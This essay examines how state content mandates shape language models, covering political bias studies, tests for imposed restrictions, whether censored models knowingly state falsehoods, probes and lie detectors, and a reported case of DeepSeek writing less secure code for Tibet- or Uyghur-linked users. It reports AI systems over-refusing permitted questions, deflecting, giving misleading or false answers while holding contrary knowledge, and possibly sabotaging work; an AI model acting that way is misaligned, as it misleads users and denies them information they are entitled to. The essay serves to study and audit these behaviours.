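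The cause of a refusal matters to regulators, even if it makes little difference to a demonstrator in Brisbane who can't get a flyer. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Board's findings with a proposed policy from the US Federal Trade Commission, which is worried about companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions". An investigator looking for a hidden ideology could easily miss a refusal that nobody planned.

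### American models disagree with one another

Models without a mandate do not share one neutral position from which Chinese or Russian models depart. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models in November and December 2024, before the American purchase conditions existed. The researchers asked each model, in up to six languages, to describe 3,991 political figures, and did not mention ideology in the request. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive each description was on a five-point scale. The researchers grouped the figures by 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation.

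Both the language of the question and the developer's region affected the ratings. As expected, the ratings differed most between American models asked in English and Chinese models asked in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models rated Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders more favourably.

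The American models also differed among themselves. Google's Gemini rated figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability more highly than the other American models did, while xAI's Grok gave higher ratings to figures associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. No American law required these differences, so companies' choices can shift a model's politics considerably.

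Chinese companies' models also differed from one another. Alibaba's Qwen was more sympathetic to the United States and Europe than other Chinese models were, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more sympathetic to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba built its model for an international market and Baidu for a domestic one.

The method has weaknesses. Each model graded its own descriptions, so the results depend partly on what each model counts as "positive". An AI model also assigned the ideological tags, and nobody checked them systematically. The researchers did not try to identify causes and do not assume that a neutral position exists, so their study shows where models disagree without establishing which are at fault.

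### Telling an imposed restriction from an absorbed one

A restriction is imposed when a developer, perhaps under a mandate, trains or programs a model to avoid a subject or favour one side. An absorbed bias comes from training text that nobody selected for its politics, such as the state-scripted news in CulturaX. Some biases fit neither description well. For example, training a model to be careful or polite might unintentionally change how it treats certain countries.

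The most direct test is to compare a model before and after post-training, which Bladon and Bent (2026) did for seven small open-weight models in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B had no clear preference before post-training but favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

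Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction associated with their developer's country. The three Western models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, all moved against China. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which also moved against China. Six out of seven could be chance (p = 0.125), but Qwen's change is far too large to be chance. Since the Western models moved too, a shift in post-training does not prove a mandate.

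Much of the apparent conflict between Bladon and Bent's findings and those of Waight and colleagues, who trace bias to the training text, arises because the two studies measure different things. Bladon and Bent mainly measure how much a model favours China overall, while Waight and colleagues mostly measure how much a model's answers differ between languages. All seven of Bladon and Bent's models favoured China slightly more in Chinese than in English even before post-training, as we would expect if they had absorbed bias from their training text. That evidence is weak, though, because an AI translated the disputes into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, and the style alone may have shifted the answers.

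*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reaches a similar result by examining models' internal activity. It describes training a pre-trained model to copy the finished version's activity on harmless prompts, then checking where the two still differ. Politically sensitive Chinese subjects produced the largest difference of any group in Qwen2.5 but did not stand out in Llama 2. This suggests the difference comes from Alibaba's post-training, although it can't show what Alibaba intended.

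Another test varies how provocatively a question is worded. Frank found that Chinese models refused even neutral questions about Tiananmen, which suggests that the topic itself is forbidden, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the wording became more provocative, which suggests general caution. A single comparison can mislead, however. In the same study, Amazon's Nova showed a 38-point gap between its treatment of Chinese political subjects and comparable ones, although no Chinese regulator supervises Amazon's training.

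| Test | Suggests an imposed restriction | Suggests another source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model before and after post-training | The behaviour appears only afterwards | It is there from the start | A mandate can also change the training data |
| Ask in several languages | The model refuses in one language what it answers fully in another | Its tone shifts towards the government that dominates the language | A model slanted in every language shows little gap |
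| Make the question milder | The model still refuses | Refusals fall, which suggests caution | It says little about slanted answers |
| Change only the country | The model refuses only about its developer's country | It refuses about every country, or every repressive one | Censored text is also mostly about the home country |
| Retrain with and without state text | Removing the text changes nothing | Removing the text changes the answers | It is too expensive for the largest models |

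Frank found that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, gave detailed, accurate answers in English to all 32 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. In Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The language test is especially useful here because the English answers show that the model had the information, so gaps in its training text can't explain the refusals.

These tests locate the stage at which a behaviour entered the model, but they don't show who made the decision or why. China's rules also cover the choice of training data, so the state could still have imposed a bias that was present before post-training. To establish that a state caused a bias, an auditor needs the model's answers and also documents such as the regulator's orders, the developer's filtering rules or the developer's instructions to its raters.

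Repealing a mandate would not remove bias that a model has absorbed from its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers addressed this kind of bias by filtering Russian state propaganda out of the data. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing accounts, so Russian web pages on some subjects mostly repeat the official one. As evidence, they cite websites that Latvia's media regulator has blocked for their links to Russian state media. A developer that filters by such a list relies partly on one state's judgment to remove another's influence.

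## Is a model that follows a mandate lying, or only keeping silent?

A model can obey many mandates honestly by refusing openly and giving the reason. It is dishonest if it states the official account as fact while holding information that contradicts it. Tests in 2026 found that several Chinese models hold such information, at least on some censored subjects. It is harder to show that a particular false answer is a lie, because the developer may have trained the model to repeat a phrase automatically.

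### Judging the six answers

Here, a model is honest if it does not assert anything its own information contradicts and does not try to create false beliefs. The full answer about the Tellmar dock shooting is therefore honest as long as the model's information supports it.

An open refusal is usually honest too. "I can't discuss this subject" is true but doesn't explain why. "The rules for this service don't allow me to discuss this event" is better, because the user learns that there is something to look up elsewhere. A refusal becomes dishonest when it gives a false reason. In some of the refusals that Noels and colleagues counted, the model said it did not know the political figure in the question. That may have been true, but a model that has information about a politician and denies having heard of her is making a false statement about itself.

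Deflection is harder to judge. The reply about Tellmar's maritime museum contains nothing false, and most people who asked about March 14, 2019 will notice that it didn't answer their question. But a student abroad who found the date in a footnote might conclude that nothing much happened. Deflection is dishonest when it is likely to leave the user with a false belief like that, and only unhelpful when the user can easily tell that the question was avoided.

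Every answer omits something, so the test for an omission has to be whether the missing fact would change what the user believes about the subject of their question. The Tellmar answer mentions a confrontation and a reopened port but no deaths, so a reader would assume that nobody died. An auditor can also check whether the model includes such facts elsewhere. If it gives the death toll for police shootings in every other city, somebody's choices produced its silence about Tellmar. This comparison is about the closest an auditor can get to observing a model "trying" to create a false belief.

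When a model substitutes an official statement for an answer, attribution matters most. "The government says the authorities acted lawfully" is true. Without the first three words, the model is making the claim itself, which is dishonest if its information shows otherwise. "Stability is the foundation of Tellmar's prosperity" is too vague for any fact to contradict, but a model that gives it in reply to a question about a shooting implies that there is nothing else to know.

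Fabrication, which looks the worst of the six, is dishonest only if the model has information that contradicts what it says. A model that blames a fuel tank because all the newspapers it was trained on did so is honest but wrong. A model that has no information about Tellmar and makes up a fuel tank is unreliable, which is a serious fault but not dishonesty. The same applies to the chatbot in Pan and Xu's study that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

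A company can also filter a model's answers before users see them. When a filter replaces a correct answer about Bucha, as probably happened with Yandex's Alice, the model's answer was honest and the company hid it. Users can't tell whether a message came from the model or the filter, so auditors of a service should judge the final message and hold the company responsible for it.

Ranking models by honesty rather than by how rarely they refuse can also reverse the order. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests in which DeepSeek refused more often than Baidu's Ernie or Alibaba's Qwen, but did so clearly and directly. The other two gave longer answers, some of them completely misleading, so DeepSeek was probably the most honest of the three on those questions.

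### Why standard honesty tests miss the problem

*The MASK Benchmark*, which compares what models state under pressure with what they believe, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also scored honesty and accuracy separately. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model from Alibaba, scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on honesty (60 percent to 56) but lower on accuracy (50 percent to 64).

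Scale Labs' public *MASK* ranking shows no clear national pattern either. DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025 scores 57 percent for honesty, and DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 scores 45 percent. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash falls between them at 49 percent.

These scores are of little use for judging mandates, because MASK puts the pressure to lie in the prompt, while a mandate can put it in the model's weights. Suppose a developer has trained a model to call the dock shooting a riot. The model will probably give that answer both under pressure and in reply to the neutral question. Its statement then matches its apparent belief, so the test scores it as honest.

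MASK also doesn't measure omission, and Scale Labs counts evasive answers towards the honesty score. A model that deflected every question would therefore score 100 percent. In practice, evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief make up about 25 to 35 percent of results.

A test for lying under a mandate has to draw out the model's information where the restriction is weak, which can be done by asking in another language. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, answered questions about Tiananmen accurately in English but refused them in Chinese, so it was keeping silent rather than lying. If it had given a false account in Chinese, its English answers would have been good evidence of dishonesty.

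### Do the models hold the suppressed facts?

If Alibaba filtered every account of a protest out of Qwen's training data, the model's false answer about that protest would be an honest mistake, and any dishonesty would be Alibaba's.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested whether a censored model knows the facts it leaves out of its answers. The researchers wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking each question ten times. Together, its answers contained 26 percent of the facts. After the model was trained further on material that didn't mention the censored subjects, its answers contained 73 percent. That training can't have taught the model about those subjects, so it must already have known much of what it left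 out.

The remaining 27 percent may be facts the model never learned. The researchers also favoured questions that drew both true and false answers over questions the models always refused, so the result may not apply to the most heavily restricted subjects.

The same study found that censored models can identify their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the Qwen models classified it as truthful or untruthful almost as well as the American model GPT-4.1 mini. Asking for a confession was less reliable. It worked fairly well with Qwen3-32B, but the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

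*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) tested five Qwen3.5 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same 90 questions, looking for "knowing falsehoods", or statements that the model believes to be false. A Claude model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. Excluding refusals, it put the likelihood above 90 percent for 10.4 percent of Kimi K3's answers and 3.7 percent of the largest Qwen3.5 model's.

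Clear falsehoods are therefore a small minority of answers, even on questions that researchers chose to provoke them. Depending on the model, 81 to 92 percent of answers were neither clearly false nor clearly truthful, and the researchers excluded these. Many may be omissions and substitutions, so a study of outright lies covers only a small part of what users see.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to separate the clearly false answers from the clearly truthful ones. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They trained the probes on other conversations, mostly ones where the text itself showed whether a statement was false. On Kimi K3 and every Qwen3.5 model except the smallest, the probes gave a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one at least 98 percent of the time.

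Kimi K3's response to a follow-up question about its truthfulness also separated the two groups almost perfectly. An admission was more likely after a false answer, but Kimi would not necessarily confess to a user.

These results suggest that the models' internal information contradicts many of their false answers. The main weakness is that the truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so a probe could partly be detecting the subject or an official tone. Answers were also labeled "deceptive" based on the judge's view of the facts, without a separate check of what each model believed.

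### DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an auditor can compare the two. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025 to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics. Each topic was linked to at least one article that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. For each topic, they counted how many of the topic's words appeared in the reasoning and how many remained in the final answer.

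The service returned neither reasoning nor an answer on twelve topics. It gave the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and a blank response for the other eight. The error message is a sort of disclosed refusal, though a cryptic one.

For another 72 of the 646 topics (11.1 percent), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's words. Most of these topics concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. R1 never did this with the 20 topics unrelated to China. Even at the same 11 percent rate, a group of 20 would contain no such cases about one time in ten. But R1 also kept a significantly larger share of the topic's words for these 20 topics, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

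An answer that uses none of the topic's words is usually a deflection, so the audit is good evidence that R1 avoided certain subjects after starting to reason about them. It is weaker evidence that R1 was hiding facts, because reasoning that repeats the words "bank protest" may contain no information about any protest.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 had left out. They gave its reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's actual answers often lacked words such as "transparency", "government" and "data", and some made more use of "innovation" and "enhance", words common in the Communist Party's newspaper. But the words most often missing included "dimension" and "core", which a censor would have no reason to remove, so much of the difference may simply be V3's style. V3 also comes from a developer under the same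 mandate, so its answers could leave out the same facts.

### Models detect the same subjects but respond differently

Frank looked for the earlier step at which a model detects that a subject is sensitive. The March 2026 study covers nine open-weight models from five developers, including Microsoft.

As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, often about 4,000. Frank fitted a simple formula to those numbers to separate 24 politically sensitive questions from 24 harmless ones. This worked perfectly for every model, but the same method worked just as well for telling food from technology, and even for separating groups assigned at random. With thousands of numbers and only 48 questions, some formula will always separate the groups. The perfect score therefore does not show that the models treat politics specially.

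A better test is whether the formula works on a subject it was not fitted on. Frank fitted it on five subjects, such as Tibet and Xinjiang, and tested it on a sixth. It classified 94 to 100 percent of the questions correctly, while formulas fitted to random groups scored about 50 percent. The models evidently have a general signal for "politically sensitive in China". Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99 percent, so a model doesn't need a Chinese mandate to have one. These scores come from the best layer in each model, which Frank chose after seeing the results, and some subjects had only two test questions. Averaged over the middle and later layers, GLM-4 scored 79 percent and Phi-4-mini scored 83 percent.

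The models answered the same questions very differently. The table shows how human reviewers classified 128 answers in Chinese, 32 from each of four models. One answer could fall into several categories.

| Model | Accurate | Official propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts | Most common kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% | Substitution |
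| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% | Substitution, often with deflection or false facts |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% | Full answer, otherwise refusal |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% | Deflection |

GLM's answers are nearly all compatible with honesty, although Zhipu works under the same law as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Phi-4-mini, which is under no Chinese mandate, deflected the most. The test used only 16 different questions, all accusatory or provocative, which may have pushed a cautious model towards evasion. The two reviewers also agreed much less about evasion, where honesty is hardest to judge, than about refusals or propaganda.

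Frank concludes that post-training mostly teaches a model what to do once it has detected a subject, and leaves its knowledge in place. 01.AI's Yi fits this account because it carried the detection signal but never refused a political question in English and rarely did in Chinese.

The evidence that models retain the facts they suppress is weaker than Frank's summary suggests. Frank weakened the signal inside three models, GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, to see whether they would then answer accurately. Their refusals disappeared, but accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and partly accurate ones from 5 to 7. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse events and described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. The recovery of 73 percent of facts from the other Qwen3 model is much better evidence that models retain what they suppress.

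### A lie or a trained habit?

A model can hold a fact without using it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or might produce the sentence as a conditioned reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

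Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they did hold the hidden belief. Three lie detectors that don't read this reasoning scored 50 to 65 percent on these models, where 50 is chance, compared with 81 to 85 percent on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

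Detectors have improved since then. In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight trained models, seven of them from the same institute, and their main probe did well on five. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged about 2 percent of honest answers, the probe typically caught only 40 percent of the lies. Such a detector is useful to an auditor but isn't accurate enough to support an accusation about a single answer.

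There is also some direct evidence that models give official answers out of habit. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had retrained to reason. The model suppressed its reasoning on censored subjects, which they interpret as a sign that it had memorised official answers. If a model goes straight from a question to a stock sentence, it may never compare that sentence with anything else it has learned.

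The distinction affects whether an answer is a lie more than whether it is dishonest. A reflexive answer still asserts something the model's own information contradicts, so it fails the first half of the definition of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* defines lying as also requiring an intention to make someone believe the statement. The evidence supports calling some false answers from Qwen3 and Kimi K3 dishonest. The tests don't support calling the models liars, and doing so draws attention away from the developers, whose intentions are easier to establish.

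### Can a model disclose its own restrictions?

An honest refusal has to tell the user that something is missing, and many refusals barely do. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason, and 72 percent of them used the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models tend to give a reason, but this helps only if it is the real one, and a model may be unable to report a restriction that its developer trained into it.

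In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes, without ever stating the rule. The share of dishes for which the model chose none of the five rose from 4 percent to about 90 percent. When asked which traditional ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before training and 0.16 or 0.07 afterward, depending on the training method. Adding 20 training examples that listed all five ingredients didn't fix this.

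The training also affected answers about other people. When asked what a professional chef would use, the original model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93 percent of dishes, while the trained versions did so for 36 or 14 percent. A similar effect would be serious under a mandate, because a model trained not to assert that police killed 31 people in Tellmar might also stop reporting that a court had found that they did.

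This evidence comes from one small model and a harmless subject. The model could not state the rule when asked, but it still had some access to the restriction, since its statements about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes fairly well. Larger models may do better. But a model can also make up a plausible rule, as Qwen3 may have done when researchers asked for its instructions about China.

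The provider can write the notice itself, so that the user does not depend on the model's account of its own training. The provider has a list of the subjects it restricts, and software around the model can attach a fixed sentence to every refusal on those subjects. This works less well for omissions and substitutions, because the software would first have to recognise that an apparently complete answer had left something out.

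### Can a model honestly obey a mandate to deny known facts?

There is a simple argument that it can't:

1. A user sincerely asks what happened, and the model holds the fact.
2. The mandate requires the model to deny that fact.
3. A denial asserts something that the model's own information contradicts.
4. An honest model never makes such an assertion.
5. So an honest model cannot obey the mandate.

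The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. A developer can make the first premise false by removing the fact from the training data. The model's denial would then be honest, but the user would be no better off, and the developer would be dishonest instead, because it created a false belief on purpose.

The third premise fails if the model attributes the denial. "The government's position is that nobody died" is true whatever happened at the docks. The statement would be misleading on its own, because a reader may assume the model has no other information. Adding "I'm not able to give other accounts" solves that. An attributed answer with a notice is honest, and it gives the user more than a refusal does.

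Disclosed silence is an objection to the second premise. Most of the rules in China forbid content but do not require a denial. A model that answers "The rules for this service don't allow me to discuss this event" says nothing false and produces no forbidden content, so it is honest and still follows the mandate. This refutes the general claim that any model under a mandate must be dishonest.

Openly declining to discuss a topic has two limits. It does not work when the mandate requires an answer, for example through a test with reference answers, because silence then counts as failure. A government may also dislike a notice that the model is withholding a fact nearly as much as the fact itself. If a chatbot discusses every strike in Tellmar's history except one, a notice on that one draws attention to it. A deflection or a smooth omission hides the gap, so a developer that wants to please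 the regulator has a reason to prefer it.

Disclosed silence also only secures honesty. The user still doesn't learn that 31 people died.

### Do any of the laws allow disclosure?

None of the laws compared here requires a chatbot to tell users when it has withheld an answer because of a state rule. The laws differ in how far they allow such disclosure.

China's rules do not forbid such a notice. Under Article 4 of the 2023 measures, providers should make their services more transparent, and under TC260-003, the 2024 technical document, they were supposed to inform users of a service's limitations. A provider could cite both in favour of a notice. The 2025 standard does not define "refusal", so when a model should refuse a question, a refusal with an explanation would presumably count.

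The standard's 5 percent limit on refusing questions about China's political system, history and similar subjects makes it hard for a model to be open about its silence. If the model can neither state a fact nor refuse the question, its developer will be tempted to have it leave the fact out or substitute something else, which the test does not penalise. The model could pass honestly by giving the official position and attributing it to the state, though a tester might object to a sentence admitting that other accounts exist.

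Russia's draft rules could leave models less room to stay silent, because a refusal might score badly against the reference answers. The planned publication of the test tasks would be a form of disclosure, since a careful reader could learn from them which subjects the state cares about, but someone asking a chatbot about Bucha would see no notice of the mandate.

South Korea's notices about generative AI and India's labels for unreliable models would not reveal that a model is withholding an answer it could have given.

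Of these texts, only the US order of July 2025 allows disclosure to make a forbidden answer acceptable, through its exception for judgments that the user can readily see. However, vendors may disclose their system prompts and specifications to the agency that buys the model. If a city resident asks a federal chatbot about a benefit and gets a slanted answer, the order does not require anyone to show that resident the instructions behind it.

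## Do mandates help or harm alignment more widely?

China's mandate has given its regulators useful practice in testing models. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to set limits on a powerful technology. But mandates can reward needless refusals, and they make safety scores harder to interpret. Nobody has yet established whether training a model to hide one subject makes it less honest or less safe on others.

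### Whose aims count?

A model can't serve everyone's aims at once. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) lists four groups whose values a developer might follow: direct users, the majority of society, vulnerable groups and policymakers. A mandate puts policymakers first, while a company that writes its own rules usually puts itself first. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives Anthropic's instructions the highest priority, followed by those of operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and then those of users.

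Alignment techniques work for any of these groups. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them to train a model on Chinese official positions. They started with a Chinese-language version of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it on 33.7 gigabytes of text, including official news, government websites and policy documents. Three other models then produced more training material. One wrote provocative questions, another answered them from the Chinese position, and a third discarded answers that were evasive, incomplete or contrary to the required values.

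The finished model, VC-LLM, averaged 4.80 out of 5 on questions in Chinese about sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity, while GPT-4o averaged 2.86. The scoring rules explain much of this gap. An answer gets 5 points if it fully matches China's mainstream values, 3 if it is neutral, and 1 if it completely contradicts those values or contains false information. An accurate answer that completely contradicts those values therefore scores no better than an invented one. Not answering gets 0, so an honest refusal scores even lower. On the 1969 fighting over Zhenbao Island, VC-LLM kept to the required values but got the time and place of the conflict wrong.

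VC-LLM is well aligned with the aims of the Chinese state. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes this kind of alignment from legitimacy, which depends on what gives someone the right to set a system's objectives and on whether the people who live under the system accept that authority as justified.

### The case for public authority

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks a company has no right to choose a model's values, however carefully it writes its rules. People in dozens of countries use Claude, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for a model. Their list had only about a 50% overlap with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and performed equally well on language and reasoning. Abiri concludes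 that public institutions should decide such principles, though not necessarily by this method.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a related case for using law as a source of a model's values. Democratic lawmaking is, at least in principle, transparent, accountable and open to public participation, while a developer's choices mostly are not.

These are good arguments for democratic rules, but they lend little support to the Chinese or Russian mandates, because voters there can't realistically remove the officials who decide what the values mean. The American purchase conditions are harder to judge because an elected president issued them, but by executive order, without the public debate and votes in Congress that give a statute its authority.

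Another argument for mandates is that models should fit their users' culture. *CVC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules, builds on the core socialist values to give developers more local and precise standards than existing tests do. A model trained mainly on English text could easily give a family in Chengdu poor advice about caring for elderly parents. That is a reason to hire local annotators and collect local data, but it doesn't justify making the model avoid the subject of Tiananmen. The Swiss developers of Apertus wrote a charter based on national traditions even though no law required one.

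The best practical argument for China's rules is that regulators learn from applying them. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that Chinese internet regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022. They learned much from years of designing tests and reviewing the results, and their enforcement became more reasonable. Some companies initially waited months for approval, and others switched from generative AI to industrial uses. Chinese developers still largely caught up with their American rivals, which Sheehan credits mainly to talent, engineering and capital, and partly to the flexible way the government wrote its rules.

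*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that these regulators could also enforce rules against catastrophic risks, since they already make companies follow far more onerous rules on content. I think they have the power to do so, because an official who can demand test results and suspend a chatbot for its politics can also suspend one that helps people make weapons. I am less convinced that they have the skills, because judging answers about separatism teaches an official little about how to tell whether an AI agent can break into a power company's network. Regulators could also have gained the same practice by testing for fraud or dangerous chemistry, without asking any political questions.

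### The case against

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. Methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, and improving them for one purpose improves them for the other. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge their decisions. Companies can also misuse these methods, and the paper's examples include Elon Musk's changes to Grok, so its argument doesn't support leaving everything to developers.

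The most basic objection to mandates is that the people affected haven't consented. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) refines this objection by requiring critics to show both that a model's built-in limits can coerce its users, which depends on background conditions, and that the coercion is unjustified. One such condition is surely whether users have alternatives. A student in Chengdu has few because the government blocks foreign chatbots, but a student in Lagos can switch from Alibaba's Qwen to Meta's Llama in an afternoon, so the mandate hardly coerces her.

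A student in Lagos who uses a Chinese model has no say in Chinese law, and she may never learn that it shaped the answer she received. Ball and Hackemann suggest that developers may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone because separate regional versions are expensive. Developers don't always do this. For example, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 readily repeats in English well-supported criticism of China.

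Vague values are a further problem. A developer can check whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, but "harming the nation's image" could cover almost any bad news. Officials can broaden the meaning of such a phrase after the developer has released the model. Ball and Hackemann worry that governments will extend "harmful content" in this way on the pretext of national security.

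Mandates can also protect the people who write them from criticism. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that Chinese regulators require providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, compared with the published standard's minimum of 500. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government that restricts criticism of itself loses a way to find out that its rules are bad. If Tellmar's chatbots can't discuss the dock shooting, they are unlikely to help a resident complain about the restriction.

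Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that this risk is exaggerated because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models. But users may not notice an omission as they would a ban. They also discuss a libertarian view that alignment research should stop, and that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) safeguard freedom, like software for evading internet censorship. They reject this view because unaligned models can also help criminals and have reportedly contributed to suicides. Instead, they want outside audits, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models to give users a real choice.

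### Why refusing is cheap

A mandate can cause over-refusal even if nobody wants it, because a developer may lose far more from a forbidden answer than from a needless refusal. The following calculation uses invented costs to illustrate this.

Suppose there is a probability *p* that answering a question would break the rule. A violation costs the developer *L*, and refusing a harmless question costs *c*. The expected cost of answering is *pL*. Refusing costs *c* only if the question was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Refusal is cheaper when

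(1 − *p*)*c* < *pL*, which means *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*).

If a violation is 100 times as bad for the developer as a needless refusal, the threshold for refusing is a 1/101, or about 1 percent, chance of a violation. The developer should then refuse a question that is 98 percent likely to be harmless. If a violation is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9 percent.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions about Tellmar's port would lead to a forbidden answer, and the developer can't tell which 20. The total harm to the developer is 20 × 100 = 2,000 if it answers everything and 980 × 1 = 980 if it refuses everything. The developer therefore refuses 980 harmless questions to avoid 20 violations.

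Better detection helps a lot. Suppose a classifier flags 100 questions, including 15 of the 20 whose answers would break the rule. The developer can refuse those 100 and answer the other 900, where the risk is only about 0.6 percent. Needless refusals fall from 980 to 85, and the total penalty is 585, with 85 for those refusals and 500 for the five violations that get through. A vague rule makes this improvement harder to achieve, because a classifier can't reliably identify violations that officials haven't clearly defined.

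China's 5 percent limit on refusing permitted questions should raise *c*, but mainly for questions like those in the test, which developers write themselves.

The formula leaves out another option for developers, which is to have the model give the official position. That passes the Chinese test, so it hurts the developer only if users notice and mind. Raising the penalty for refusals without also testing accuracy could simply produce more official answers. This may partly explain why Qwen's refusals fell over several generations while its official framing increased, although Alibaba has not given a reason for the change.

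The same incentives exist without a mandate. An American company that fears a lawsuit or a scandal also has a large *L*, so its model may refuse too much. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety refusals are hard to tell from political censorship.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

The best-known evidence that political training affects unrelated work comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the company's tests of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, without the filters DeepSeek applies on its own service.

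CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied the system prompt, for example by saying that the code was for "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It tested 121 wordings five times on each task, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another model graded the code for security flaws, and its grades matched a human's on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

With no added context, 19 percent of R1's programs were vulnerable. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16 percent for a Western open model, so R1's rate was ordinary by this measure. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, which is relative to the baseline.

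Uren suspects that CrowdStrike chose its most striking result, and a rough calculation supports this. Each wording produced 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and the answers are independent, chance would produce a rise that large about once in 70 comparisons, or once or twice in the roughly 120 that CrowdStrike made. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Those effects would be better evidence, but CrowdStrike doesn't give their sizes.

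In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 repeatedly built sites with severe flaws, and the one CrowdStrike describes left the administrator's page open to anyone. A site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

If the effect is real, it has several possible explanations:

- **Sabotage.** DeepSeek could have trained R1 to write bad code for certain groups. CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely.
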